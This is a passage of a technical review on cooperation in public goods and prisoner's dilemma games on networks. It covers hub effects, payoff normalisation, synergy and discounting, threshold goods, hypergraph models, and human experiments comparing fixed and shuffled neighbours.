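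Later studies found that other changes favouring hubs also generally help cooperation. According to Perc and colleagues, it helps if players with few links contribute the most, or if players with many links receive the largest share of each pool, but cooperation suffers if hubs contribute the most. *Effect of the degree correlation in public goods game on scale-free networks* (2009) analyses a double star like the one above to study the effect of hubs linking mainly to other hubs. This harms cooperation because hubs lose their advantage, whereas linking hubs to players with few links lets cooperation start at a lower r.

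### What the leaves pay

When each cooperator splits a fixed total contribution across its games, a hub benefits at its neighbours' expense. In the game between hub A and one of its cooperating leaves, the leaf contributes ten times as much as the hub but receives the same share.

When r is above 1, universal cooperation can leave some players worse off with a cost per player, but not with a cost per game. If all 38 players in the example cooperate at r = 1.2, each hub earns 6.03 and each leaf loses 0.12. Leaves then gain only when r exceeds 1.37. They keep contributing even at a loss because a leaf's only neighbour is its hub, a rich cooperator.

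Santos, Santos and Pacheco suggest that in successful communities the act of giving may matter more than the amount. Halliday objects that people may judge a contribution relative to the giver's income, and would then see a rich player who gives little as a defector. The objection is a serious one here, because at r = 1.5 a hub in the fully cooperative double star earns about 80 times as much as a leaf but gives the same amount. When players copy successful neighbours, the leaves' opinion of the hub has no effect, since they respond only to how much it earns.

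### Dividing payoffs by the number of games

Hubs in this model earn a lot partly because they play many games. If players copy whoever earns most per game, this advantage largely disappears. In the double star with a cost per game, the cooperating hub A initially earns 0.09 per game and its defecting leaves earn 0.75, so A is likely to copy them and they will not copy A. With a cost per player, A and its leaves both earn about 0.19 per game. Cooperation therefore no longer spreads around A, but defection still spreads around the defecting hub B, because B's cooperating leaves earn less than B under both conventions.

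Simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player game in which defecting always gives a higher payoff, give similar results. *Diversity of reproduction rate supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2008) found that normalising payoffs can eliminate the advantage of scale-free networks. Cooperation recovered when the model made it harder for players with few links to pass on their strategy than for players with many links (hubs). This restores the hubs' influence, so they can support cooperation without high payoffs, as long as others copy them more.

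A charge for taking part has a similar effect to normalisation. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* compares scale-free networks with random regular graphs in the same two-player game, and finds that the charge removes the benefit of uneven networks. In the double star with a cost per player, a charge of 0.2 per game is enough to drop hub A's payoff below that of its defecting leaves, because A pays it 20 times and each leaf pays it twice. On a regular graph everyone would pay the same, so the charge would change nothing.

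The result therefore depends on where zero lies on the payoff scale. This does not matter on regular graphs, but on an uneven network, adding a constant to the payoff of every game raises or lowers hubs' total payoffs relative to their neighbours'.

### Separating hubs from large groups

In the 2008 model, a player with many links also organises a large group, but real people with many links may work only in small ones. For example, a scientist may have a hundred co-authors and write each paper with two or three of them. *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale* (2010) points out that a network of co-authors doesn't record who worked together on which paper.

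Gómez-Gardeñes, Vilone and Sánchez (2011), in *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities*, kept the hubs but gave every group the same size. They built networks of 5,000 players from groups of three, four or five. Each newcomer formed a group by choosing partners either at random or with probability proportional to the number of groups those partners already belonged to. Random choice gave players fairly similar numbers of links, while proportional choice produced scale-free networks. They started with about equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, ran the game for 50,000 rounds and averaged the results over 100 starting arrangements.

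| Copying rule | Cost per game | Cost per player |
|---|---|---|
| Look at one random partner, copy if richer (the 2008 rule) | Cooperation starts near r/G = 0.5 on both networks and then rises faster on the random one | Starts near 0.2 on the scale-free network and 0.5 on the random one |
| Copy any partner, in proportion to payoff | No difference between the networks | Starts earlier on the scale-free network, by a smaller margin |
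| Copy the richest partner, if richer than oneself | Starts near 0.5 on both; the random network reaches full cooperation sooner | Starts near zero on the scale-free network, but the random one reaches full cooperation much sooner |

With a cost per game, scale-free networks did no better than random ones under any rule, and sometimes did worse. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues conclude that the scale-free advantage reported for this cost convention in 2008 arose because players with more neighbours also organised larger groups.

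With a cost per player, cooperation still appears at a lower r on scale-free networks, but it doesn't always become universal at a lower r. Under the 2008 rule, some runs end in full cooperation and others in a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors, and with groups of four or five, the random network has more cooperators at large r. When players copy their richest partner, the average share of cooperators on the scale-free network stays at one half over a range of r, because some runs end with everyone cooperating and others with everyone defecting. The researchers believe the outcome depends on the hubs' initial strategies.

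In groups of three, an onset at r/G = 0.2 means r = 0.6, so each unit that a player contributes returns 0.6 to the group. Cooperators spread there although cooperation makes the population poorer. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak described this harmful prosociality under weak selection, again with a fixed cost per producer. An earlier onset of cooperation therefore does not always benefit the population, and a comparison that reports only r/G can hide the point where r falls below 1.

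### When the links change

The feedback that makes a cooperating hub rich takes time, because its neighbours must first copy it and then keep playing with it. In *Public goods games on random hyperbolic graphs*, Duh, Gosak and Perc tested the game on networks drawn at random in a curved space, which have many features of real networks. Cooperation again did better on the more uneven networks. But when the researchers mixed the connections during the game, cooperators did worse on every network, whether the mixing favoured links between players with similar or different numbers of neighbours. A plausible reason is that a hub loses the neighbours it has converted before it benefits from their contributions.

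Erovenko and Broom (2024) let players move around the network and play a public goods game with those they met. They compared several kinds of random network and found that the type mattered only when the average number of links was small. With enough links, the outcome matched that of a network in which everyone is linked to everyone else.

### Selection strength or payoff accounting?

The weak-selection study in which strong unevenness hurt cooperation used averaged payoffs and a fixed cost per game, the two choices that favour hubs least. Santos, Santos and Pacheco used summed payoffs and found the largest effect with a fixed cost per player. To separate accounting from selection strength, one can hold selection weak and change only the accounting. The coalescence times for the star make this easy. For a star with very many leaves, pairwise comparison and weak selection, the critical synergy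 factors are:

| | Cost per game | Cost per player |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs averaged over games | 4 | 4 |
| Payoffs summed over games | 1.5 | Approaches 0 |

With summed payoffs and a cost per player, each cooperating leaf brings the hub r/4 from their shared game, while the hub contributes 1 in total however many leaves it has. The cost therefore matters less as the star grows. The threshold r is 1.71 with nine leaves and 0.23 with 99, so weak selection can favour contributing even to pools that shrink what players put in. With the same accounting, weak selection thus reproduces the most striking feature of the strong-selection simulations, cooperation at very low r.

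In the simulations with equal groups, scale-free networks had no advantage for cooperation under strong selection when payoffs were summed and each game had a cost. In the prisoner's dilemma, strong selection with normalised payoffs can also remove their advantage.

Selection strength affects cooperation even on networks without hubs. Under pairwise comparison on a large square lattice, cooperators need r/G above 1 when selection is weak, but can survive from about 0.75 when it is strong, because clusters protect them. Moving from the lattice to a scale-free network with a fixed cost per player lowers the threshold much more, to 0.3. Strong selection also allows lasting mixtures of cooperators and defectors, and can make the outcome depend on the initial strategies of a few hubs.

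## When each extra contributor adds more or less than the last

The thresholds so far assume that every contribution adds the same amount to the pool, which is rarely true of real pools. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* repeats an observation by Archetti and Scheuring that nobody has reported a linear public good outside laboratory games. Microbes that release a digestive enzyme are a typical case. The first few cells may add the most, because extra enzyme is useless once the food is saturated. But some reactions speed up as enzyme accumulates, so later cells add more than earlier ones.

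Li and colleagues model both possibilities with one number, λ. The first cooperator in a group adds b to the pool, the second adds bλ, the third bλ², and so on. With i cooperators, each of the G members receives

(b/G) × (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(i−1)),

and each cooperator pays c. When λ is below 1, returns diminish, which biologists call discounting. When it is above 1, contributions reinforce one another, which they call synergy. At λ = 1 this is the linear game with b = rc.

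The table shows what each member of a group of five receives when b = 4 and c = 1.

| Cooperators in the group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.52 | 2.17 | 2.75 | 3.28 |
| λ = 1 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| λ = 1.1 | 0.80 | 1.68 | 2.65 | 3.71 | 4.88 |

A defector still earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator in the same group, but the return on a player's own contribution now depends on how many others contribute. With λ = 1.1, the fourth cooperator raises its own share by 1.06 and the fifth by 1.17, so a player gains by contributing if at least three others do. With λ = 0.9, the fifth cooperator gets back only 0.52.

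Suppose a large population forms groups of five at random. Rare cooperators spread if b/c is above 5, whatever λ is, because they are usually the only contributors in their group. Rare defectors fail to spread if b/c is above 5/λ⁴, which is 7.62 for λ = 0.9 and 3.42 for λ = 1.1. When b/c is between 5 and 5/λ⁴, discounting lets cooperators and defectors coexist, while synergy favours whichever strategy is already common enough.

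### The condition on a regular graph

Li and colleagues put these payoffs on a regular graph with death-birth updating, summed payoffs and groups made of a player and its neighbours. The ring is simple enough to solve by hand. At the end of a long row of cooperators, either the first defector or the last cooperator may die. In the first case, the cooperator competing for the site leads by (b/3)(2 + 2λ + λ²) − 3c, and in the second by (b/3)(1 + 2λ + 2λ²) − 3c. Both deaths are equally likely, so weak selection favours cooperation when the sum is positive:

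b/c > 18/(3λ² + 4λ + 3).

This is 1.99 for λ = 0.9, 1.8 for the linear game and 1.63 for λ = 1.1.

With more neighbours, Li and colleagues use pair approximation. A cooperator again has one more cooperating neighbour than a defector, on average, but the value of that neighbour now depends on the share x of cooperators in the population. The cooperators' average lead works out as

lead(x) = b × λ^((k−2)x) × (A + Bx) − (k + 1)c,

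where A = [(k + 1)λ² + 2kλ + k² − 1]/[k(k + 1)] and B = (k − 2)(λ² − 1)/k. At λ = 1 the x drops out, which recovers the linear threshold.

In a large population, weak selection favours a lone cooperator if this lead is positive on average over all x, with weight 2(1 − x). Low values of x count most because a lone cooperator's descendants must get through the early stages before they can reach the later ones. For a lone defector the weight is 2x. The conditions coincide in the linear game but separate when λ differs from 1. With four neighbours the thresholds for b/c are:

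| λ | Selection favours a lone cooperator above | Selection opposes a lone defector above | Random groups of five: selection favours a lone cooperator above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.18 | 4.60 | 5.71 |
| 1 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 3.07 | 2.81 | 4.37 |

Synergy makes cooperation easier to start and easier still to defend, and discounting does the reverse.

The example with b = 4 and c = 1 shows why a single threshold can mislead. With λ = 0.9, cooperators lead by 0.25 when they are very rare and trail by 1.06 when nearly everyone cooperates. The lead reaches zero at about 17% cooperators. Weak selection works against a lone cooperator because the later losses exceed the early gain. But in a population large enough for selection to outweigh chance, the same payoffs should keep cooperators at around 17%.

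Li and colleagues also ran simulations with λ = 0.9 and 1.1, at selection strength 0.01. The fixation probability again crossed 1/N close to the predicted b/c. The prediction was least accurate on random graphs with an average of ten neighbours and λ = 1.1.

One source of error is that the derivation raises λ to the average number of cooperators in a group, instead of averaging the powers of λ across groups. Suppose half the groups contain no cooperators besides the player in question and half contain four, so the average is two. At λ = 1.1, the derivation uses 1.1² = 1.21, while the true average of 1.1⁰ and 1.1⁴ is 1.23. This difference is small, but at λ = 2 the derivation would use 4 when the true average is 8.5. The formula is therefore most reliable near λ = 1, the range that the simulations cover.

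### Can synergy and local interaction hurt each other?

In the linear game, more neighbours always make cooperation harder. Under weak synergy, Li and colleagues found that the threshold for cooperation first rises and then falls towards zero as the number of neighbours grows, so a moderate number is worst for cooperation. They conclude that synergy works "with strangers but not with neighbours", and that synergy and local interaction together can be worse for cooperation than either alone.

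The result is correct, but the conclusion depends on what one compares. In this model a player with more neighbours also plays in larger groups. To separate the two effects, one can calculate the threshold for random groups of the same size, with no network at all. For λ = 1.05:

| Neighbours (k) | Group size | Network, no synergy | Synergy, random groups | Synergy and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
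| 4 | 5 | 3.57 | 4.68 | 3.31 |
| 20 | 21 | 19.17 | 14.70 | 13.44 |
| 45 | 46 | 44.08 | 18.96 | 18.33 |
| 100 | 101 | 99.04 | 9.37 | 9.38 |

The rise and fall also appears in random groups, so it comes from group size rather than the network. A larger group divides each contribution among more people, and this effect is stronger at first. But the value of later contributions grows exponentially, and eventually this matters more. In a group of 101 with λ = 1.05, the last contributor adds about 130 times as much as the first. At any group size, combining the network with synergy does better than the network alone, and it also does better than synergy alone until the groups become so large that the network hardly matters. The difference in the last row is smaller than the error from the averaging approximation.

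In random groups, discounting lets cooperators and defectors coexist, while synergy favours whichever strategy is already common. Li and colleagues also suggest that weak synergy leads to coexistence, as in the snowdrift game, where local interaction is known to hurt cooperation, but that explanation fails because it attributes the effect of discounting to synergy.

### Goods that need a minimum number of contributors

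Some goods, such as a crowdfunded project that must reach a funding target, are worth nothing until enough people contribute. The first contributions add nothing, the one that reaches the minimum provides the good's full value, and any further ones add nothing.

Czárán and Scheuring (2025), in *Weak selection helps cheap but harms expensive cooperation in spatial threshold dilemmas*, studied a threshold public good on a lattice of 90,000 players with eight neighbours each. A player earns 1 if its group of nine contains at least T cooperators and 0 otherwise, and a cooperator loses c either way.

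In random groups of nine with T = 4 and c = 0.15, contributing helps a player only if exactly three of the other eight contribute, because the group then needs one more contribution to reach the threshold. The chance of this exceeds 0.15 when the share of cooperators is between about 20% and 57%. Cooperators therefore die out if they start below about 20% and otherwise settle at about 57%.

On the lattice, neighbours compete for each other's sites. The better-paid one wins with probability

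1/2 + (σ/2) × (payoff difference)/(1 + c),

where σ measures selection strength, from 0 for pure chance to 1. With T = 4 and players who stay put, the effect of σ depends on the cost. At c = 0.15 and below, weaker selection leaves more cooperators. At c = 0.20 and above, stronger selection does.

Czárán and Scheuring attribute this to the shapes of the clusters. Stronger selection breaks large patches of either strategy into many small ones, which helps the rarer strategy. When the cost of cooperation is low, the rarer strategy is defection. A lone defector among well-supported cooperators earns 0.15 more than they do, so it wins against one of them 56.5% of the time at σ = 1 but only 50.7% at σ = 0.1. Strong selection thus creates many small patches of defectors. They stay small because defectors without enough cooperators nearby earn nothing and lose to the cooperators around them.

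When cooperators must give up a lot to contribute, they are rare and survive only in clusters that can meet the minimum by themselves. Strong selection removes stragglers and keeps these clusters compact, so when defectors split one in two, both halves are often still large enough. Under weak selection, the clusters grow irregular arms, which defectors cut off in fragments too small to produce anything. Czárán and Scheuring support this account with snapshots and videos of the lattice, but it is an interpretation of the patterns. Their approximation, which tracks only pairs of players, cannot reproduce the effect.

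Czárán and Scheuring found that movement destroys cooperation, and they found no intermediate optimum like the one in two-player games on the square lattice. With T = 4 and a cost above 0.15, defectors always won once players swapped places more than about 0.3 times per contest. On a well-mixed lattice, adjacent competitors have equally many cooperators in their groups on average, so a cooperator's average payoff is lower than a defector's by the cost of contributing.

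### Groups that are given directly

In most of the models so far, a group is a player and its neighbours. A hypergraph, also called a higher-order network, instead lists each group's members directly, and all members of a group can then copy one another. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues also listed members directly, to separate group size from the number of links.

Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, use this to study the same pool as Li and colleagues, with the same factor λ. Every player belongs to m groups of equal size and sums its payoffs, and updating is death-birth, with a preference for neighbours who share more groups with the player. Their method extends pair approximation by tracking the make-up of whole groups, which avoids the averaging shortcut. For groups of three in a large population, cooperation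 needs

b/c > 36m²(2m − 1) / {(m + 1)[λ²(4m² + 3) + λ(8m² − 6) + 3(2m − 1)²]}.

| Groups per player (m) | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.19 | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 2.59 | 2.40 | 2.23 |
| Without limit | 3.21 | 3.00 | 2.81 |

When group size is fixed, having more contacts always makes cooperation harder, even under synergy. This supports the view that the hump Li and colleagues found comes from larger groups. At λ = 1 the threshold is Gm/(m + 1). For groups of two, this is the same as the earlier condition for a pool on each link. Two million simulated runs per setting agreed with the theory.

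In *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks* (2020), Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues kept the linear game but changed the copying rule. A player picks one of its groups at random and copies the member with the highest payoff, with a probability proportional to the difference between their payoffs. Each payoff is an average over games. They simulated 1,000 players in random groups of two to five.

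When players belonged to many groups, cooperation started at r/G = 1, as in a large well-mixed population. It started at a lower r/G when there were just enough groups to connect everyone, and lowest for groups of five, probably because cooperators could survive in partly isolated areas of the network. Hubs raised the threshold back towards 1, which fits the earlier finding that averaging payoffs removes the hubs' advantage.

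Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues also let r depend on group size G, as αG^β, while keeping the pool linear within each group. When β = 2 and each player belongs to equal numbers of two-person and five-person groups, the critical α is 0.29. Contributing then lowers a player's payoff in the smaller groups and raises it by about the same amount in the larger ones. They also applied this model to papers in 13 physics journals and estimated that collaboration in *Physical Review Letters* is most productive with three authors. The estimate assumes that authors already choose the best team sizes, so it largely reflects how common each size is.

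A stronger claim for groups comes from Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023), in *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*. They mixed two-player and three-player games on random hypergraphs of 1,000 players, with summed payoffs and pairwise comparison. Mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0, a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator −0.5. The three-player game adds a further number, the advantage g of cooperating over defecting when exactly one of the other two cooperates. With these payoffs, cooperators can survive once the share of three-player games exceeds

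2/(2g + 1).

At g = 2.5, the value used for the main results, this is one third. When half the games have three players, cooperators die out if they start below 21% and otherwise settle at 79%. These figures come from a calculation for a well-mixed population, and the simulations matched them. The network therefore has little effect, and the outcome depends mainly on the payoffs.

The payoffs are also unlike those of a public good. If everyone in a group receives the same share and cooperators pay a cost, g must be below 2 with these numbers. The closest public good is a threshold good that gives each member 1.5 if at least two of the three contribute, at a cost of 0.5 to each contributor. Here g = 1, so cooperation would need more than two thirds of the games to have three players. The explosive cooperation that Civilini and colleagues describe is then the familiar behaviour of a threshold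 good, in which cooperators need a critical mass because a player gains by contributing only when that contribution completes the minimum. *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (2026) goes further and argues that the three-player games create no new large-scale behaviour, since simulations with only pairwise games gave the same critical behaviour.

The effect of mixing group sizes on hypergraphs also depends on the game. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Group Cooperation on Heterogeneous Higher-Order Networks* (2025) reports that it lowers the threshold in multiplayer snowdrift games but hardly affects public goods games.

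### Why exact results are scarce

The linear game needs only pairwise coalescence times, because its condition contains products of at most two strategies. Non-linear payoffs produce longer products, as a group of three shows. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. The pool is

b × [(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + (λ − 1)(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + (λ − 1)²x₁x₂x₃].

With three cooperators and λ = 1.1, the bracket is 3 + 0.3 + 0.01 = 3.31, which matches 1 + λ + λ². At λ = 1 only the first sum remains. The condition for cooperation multiplies the payoff by the strategy of a competitor, who may belong to none of the same groups, so the products contain up to four strategies. Their averages depend on when the copying histories of three or four players meet, which cannot be determined from the meeting times of pairs alone.

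The problem can arise even in two-player games. Zhang and colleagues derive an exact condition for any two-player game on any network, and it includes three-player coalescence times multiplied by S + T − R − P, in the usual payoff notation. This sum is zero in the donation game, so the three-player times drop out. In a two-player pool with factor λ, the sum is b(1 − λ)/2, so they remain whenever there is synergy or discounting (λ ≠ 1).

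According to Sheng and colleagues, the exact method for groups of size G requires solving a system of equations whose size grows as N^(G+1). With 100 players, there are around 100 million unknowns for groups of three and 10 billion for groups of four, and they consider the method infeasible for groups of four or more. The calculation is easier on regular graphs. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) derives a replicator equation for any multiplayer game with any number of strategies under weak selection, and a computer can solve this equation in polynomial time.

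The exact method can fail when players copy differently, because it traces histories backwards and so requires every strategy to have come from one particular player. If people conform, so that two cooperators in a group influence a third member more than twice as much as one would, the strategy comes from the group as a whole. Sheng and colleagues can still treat this case with their approximation. For groups of three, they found that conformity raises the b/c that cooperation needs, because a new cooperator is nearly always in the minority, while a preference for novelty lowers it.

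## Experiments with people on networks

Every threshold so far depends on a rule for copying, and experiments can test whether people behave as if they follow one. Researchers place volunteers on a virtual network and pay them what they earn in the game. In each round, a player either cooperates with all neighbours or defects against all of them. In the usual control, the computer gives everyone new neighbours every round, which breaks up any cluster of cooperators. If clusters protect cooperators, cooperation should last longer with fixed neighbours.

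### Networks that made no difference

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 German students into groups of 16, each on a 4 by 4 lattice whose edges wrapped around. The students played a prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds. With each neighbour, a player earned €0.30 if both cooperated, €0.10 if both defected, €0.40 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing for cooperating with a defector. This is a donation game with b = €0.30 and c = €0.10, plus a fixed €0.10 per neighbour. Players in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours, and players in the other ten got new ones each round. In both treatments, about 70% of players cooperated at the start and cooperation then declined, with no significant difference between the two.

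Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, compared contributions on five networks. They recruited players online for ten-round games in which each of 24 players had five neighbours. Players received 10 points per round and chose how many to contribute, and each contributed point returned 0.4 points to the contributor and 0.4 to every neighbour. The networks ranged from four separate groups of six, with a clustering coefficient of 1, to a random regular graph with a coefficient of 0.09. Over 23 games, contributions fell in much the same way on all five.

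*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) describes the largest experiment, which tested the prediction that uneven networks favour cooperation. In it, 1,229 students from 42 Spanish schools played at the same time, 625 on a square lattice and 604 on a network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7 units, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. Over 51 rounds, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks.

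The students then played 59 rounds with changing neighbours. Cooperation was low from the start of this part, but they had already played 51 rounds, so the comparison can't separate the effect of changing neighbours from that of experience.

The uneven network may also have had less chance to help cooperation in the experiment than in simulations. In simulations, hubs help mainly because they earn large total payoffs that their neighbours can see. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues showed students their neighbours' payoffs per link, so that nobody could guess how many neighbours another player had. This also hid the hubs' large totals from the players who might have copied them.

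### A test of b/c > k

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that most earlier experiments had failed because the benefit of cooperating was too small for the number of neighbours. They put players on a ring and varied both. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60 points.

In a laboratory experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with two neighbours each (k = 2) and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when the computer shuffled positions every round. In an online experiment, 1,163 people played 15 rounds in groups of about 24, with b/c and k each set to 2, 4 or 6. Where b/c exceeded k, cooperation levelled off after an initial adjustment, and cooperators came to have more cooperating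 neighbours than defectors did. Where b/c was equal to k or lower, cooperation kept falling and cooperators did not cluster in this way. Cooperation also declined in three control conditions where b/c exceeded k but positions were shuffled.

The table compares the experiments with the exact death-birth threshold for the donation game in a population of the same size. The prisoner's dilemma that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used has no single values of b and c, so its entry is the generalised ratio that Rand and colleagues use, (R + T − S − P)/(T + P − R − S).

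| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours | b/c | b/c needed | Did a fixed network sustain cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | No |
| Suri and Watts, connected networks | 24 | 5 | 3.33 | 7.86 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | About 4 | No |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | About 8 | 2 | 6 | About 3 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 2 | 4 and 6 | 2.2 | Yes |
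| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Yes |

In Suri and Watts's experiment, a contributor loses 0.6 points for each point contributed, or 0.12 per neighbour, and each neighbour gains 0.4, so the benefit-to-cost ratio is 3.33. Rand and colleagues give 2.67 for this experiment, which is the ratio for four neighbours instead of five. Both ratios are far below the threshold.

Weak-selection theory gives another reason to expect Suri and Watts's result. In their game a contribution reaches only direct neighbours, and in the theory clustering affects the threshold only when pools reach people two steps away. None of these experiments included such pools.

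The lattice of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues is the clear exception, because cooperation collapsed there even though the ratio was high enough. Rand and colleagues reply that the study had only one network of each kind, and so only two independent observations, and that teenagers may experiment more than older players. Both points are fair, but they explain the failure only after the fact.

### How well does the rule fit?

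Rand and colleagues' results support a difference between high and low b/c relative to k more firmly than they support the exact threshold. The online experiment had only four sessions for each combination of b/c and k. When they controlled for b/c itself, the difference in final cooperation between the two sides of the threshold was only just significant (P = 0.047). Among the three combinations above the threshold, final cooperation was highest with four neighbours and b/c = 6, the closest to the threshold, and lowest with two neighbours and b/c = 6, the furthest above it.

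Sessions also ranged from 15 to 34 players. Under the exact formula, with four neighbours and b/c = 6, selection favours cooperation only in groups of more than 20.

The required b/c also depends on the copying rule. Under the imitation rule, where players weigh their own payoff along with their neighbours', cooperation in a population of 24 needs a b/c above 5 with two neighbours and above 9.57 with four. Only one of the three successful combinations meets this condition, and none meets the condition for pairwise comparison. If copying produced these results, players must have largely ignored their own payoffs, which is a strange assumption since they were paid for their own points.

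Behaviour other than copying can lead to the same rule. Rand and colleagues point out that when b/c exceeds k, a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to break even, because it pays ck and receives b. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would then behave much as the theory predicts. This doesn't explain the Spanish students, most of whom stopped cooperating even though a cooperator in their game could never earn less than zero.

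Reciprocity is another candidate. Suppose a player's chance of cooperating rises by s as the share of its neighbours who cooperated in the last round goes from none to all. A player who cooperates then raises each neighbour's chance of cooperating next round by s/k. Over k neighbours this brings back sb on average, at a cost of ck, so cooperating pays for itself one round later if

b/c > k/s.

With s = 1 this is again b/c > k. Further responses in later rounds would lower the threshold a little. Shuffling removes the return, because the people who respond are no longer the player's neighbours, so reciprocity also predicts the difference between fixed and shuffled networks. In the data of Traulsen and colleagues, fewer than half of players cooperated even when all their neighbours had done so. This means s was below one half and the threshold above 8, while the actual b/c was 3.

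Rand and colleagues argue against a pure repeated-game explanation because cooperation also fell in earlier experiments with fixed partners. But in most of those experiments, the benefit was also too low for this kind of reciprocity.

### Measured selection strength

Traulsen and colleagues measured how people update their strategies. They compared each player with the highest-earning neighbour using the other strategy, and fitted the S-shaped function of the pairwise comparison rule to the probability of switching. The fitted selection strength was δ = 1.20 ± 0.25 per euro. At that value, a player copies a neighbour who earned €0.40 more with a probability of 62%, and one who earned €1 more with a probability of 77%.

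In units where c = 1, this is δ = 0.12, or a noise K of about 8. In simulations of the public goods game on a square lattice, cooperators and defectors no longer coexist in the long run once K reaches about 10. The games differ, so the comparison is rough, but by it these students fall between the weak-selection limit and the strong selection used in most simulations. Traulsen and colleagues conclude that weak-selection results may not always apply to people.

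The fit improves when cooperators and defectors have separate curves. When a player's highest-earning neighbour with the opposite strategy earned the same amount as the player, the fitted curves give a cooperator about a 53% chance of switching to defection and a defector about a 31% chance of switching to cooperation. None of the four standard copying rules has this bias towards defection.

In the first rounds, 62% of choices matched the strategy of the best-paid player in the neighbourhood, including the chooser. With only two strategies, random choices would match half the time. The share of choices that imitation could not explain fell by about 4% per round, which implies that about 84% matched by the end. This rise is not strong evidence of imitation, because by then most players were defecting and defectors usually earned the most, so a player who defected out of habit would count as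 an imitator.

### Exploration

Players also switch strategy when all their neighbours use the same one as they do. Traulsen and colleagues found that defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time, and cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time. The second figure comes from only 45 cases, because groups of cooperators were rare. Models with mutation usually assume a far lower rate. When the researchers simulated players who either copied their best-paid neighbour or chose at random at the measured rates, the results were almost identical with fixed and shuffled neighbours, as in the experiment.

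Exploration harms clusters of cooperators because a single defector inside a cluster does well, and its neighbours can then copy it. Rand and colleagues measured how often players explored in their online games.

| Spontaneous switch | b/c at or below k | b/c above k |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator among cooperators turns to defection | 14.1% | 5.1% |
| Defector among defectors turns to cooperation | 15.7% | 17.4% |

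They calculate that with 5.1% exploration, the lower of the two rates, cooperation needs b/c above 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four. All their successful combinations exceed the relevant threshold. The threshold for four neighbours is below the 5.5 that a group of 24 needs with no exploration, so it presumably applies to a much larger population.

A bigger problem for the theory is that the rate of leaving a cooperative neighbourhood depended on the payoffs. Models treat exploration as random error at a fixed rate, but this pattern suggests that some switches were deliberate. Rand and colleagues suggest that the students in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues explored so much because they correctly judged the game to be a bad one for cooperators.

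### Responding to neighbours' choices

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no sign that students used payoffs to choose. The neighbours' choices predicted a student's next choice, but the largest payoff difference the student saw in the neighbourhood did not. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected showed little response, or became slightly less likely to cooperate. The researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. Some other students nearly always cooperated, and some almost never did.

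Conditional cooperation can make the network irrelevant, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose each player contributes a + s × (the average contribution of its neighbours in the last round). On a regular graph every player is a neighbour of exactly k others, and counts 1/k in each of their averages. Averaged over the whole population, the next round's contribution is therefore

a + s × (the population's last average),

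whatever the pattern of links. Triangles make neighbours more alike but leave the average where it was.

In one series of experiments by Suri and Watts, a computer secretly played four of the 24 positions and either always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. People contributed more when they had a generous neighbour and less when they had a selfish one. Linked players in the same neighbourhood became more similar. Clustering strengthened the influence of both generous and selfish players, but the effect on the average contribution was no larger on highly clustered networks.

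Straight-line responses are only an approximation, because a moody player's response also depends on its own last choice. The level of cooperation then depends again on the number of links between cooperators, so clusters could in principle matter. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) put moody players, constant cooperators and constant defectors on very different networks and found the same level of cooperation as in a well-mixed population.

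Cooperation also did not spread far. When Suri and Watts placed the generous computer players in adjacent pairs, people next to two of them contributed more than people next to none, but less than people next to one. Having two reliable contributors as neighbours apparently led some players to free-ride. People two steps away from the computer players contributed slightly less than players in the same positions had in games without them.

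*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) offers an alternative to reciprocity as an explanation of the Spanish data. It fits the data with a model in which players weigh their own gain against conforming to what others do.

In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011), cooperation stayed high when players could often change their links, but failed when they could change them rarely or not at all. Players dropped defectors and linked to cooperators. The benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was only 2 and players had about three neighbours each, so the reward for cooperating came from keeping partners.

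### Learning from one's own earnings

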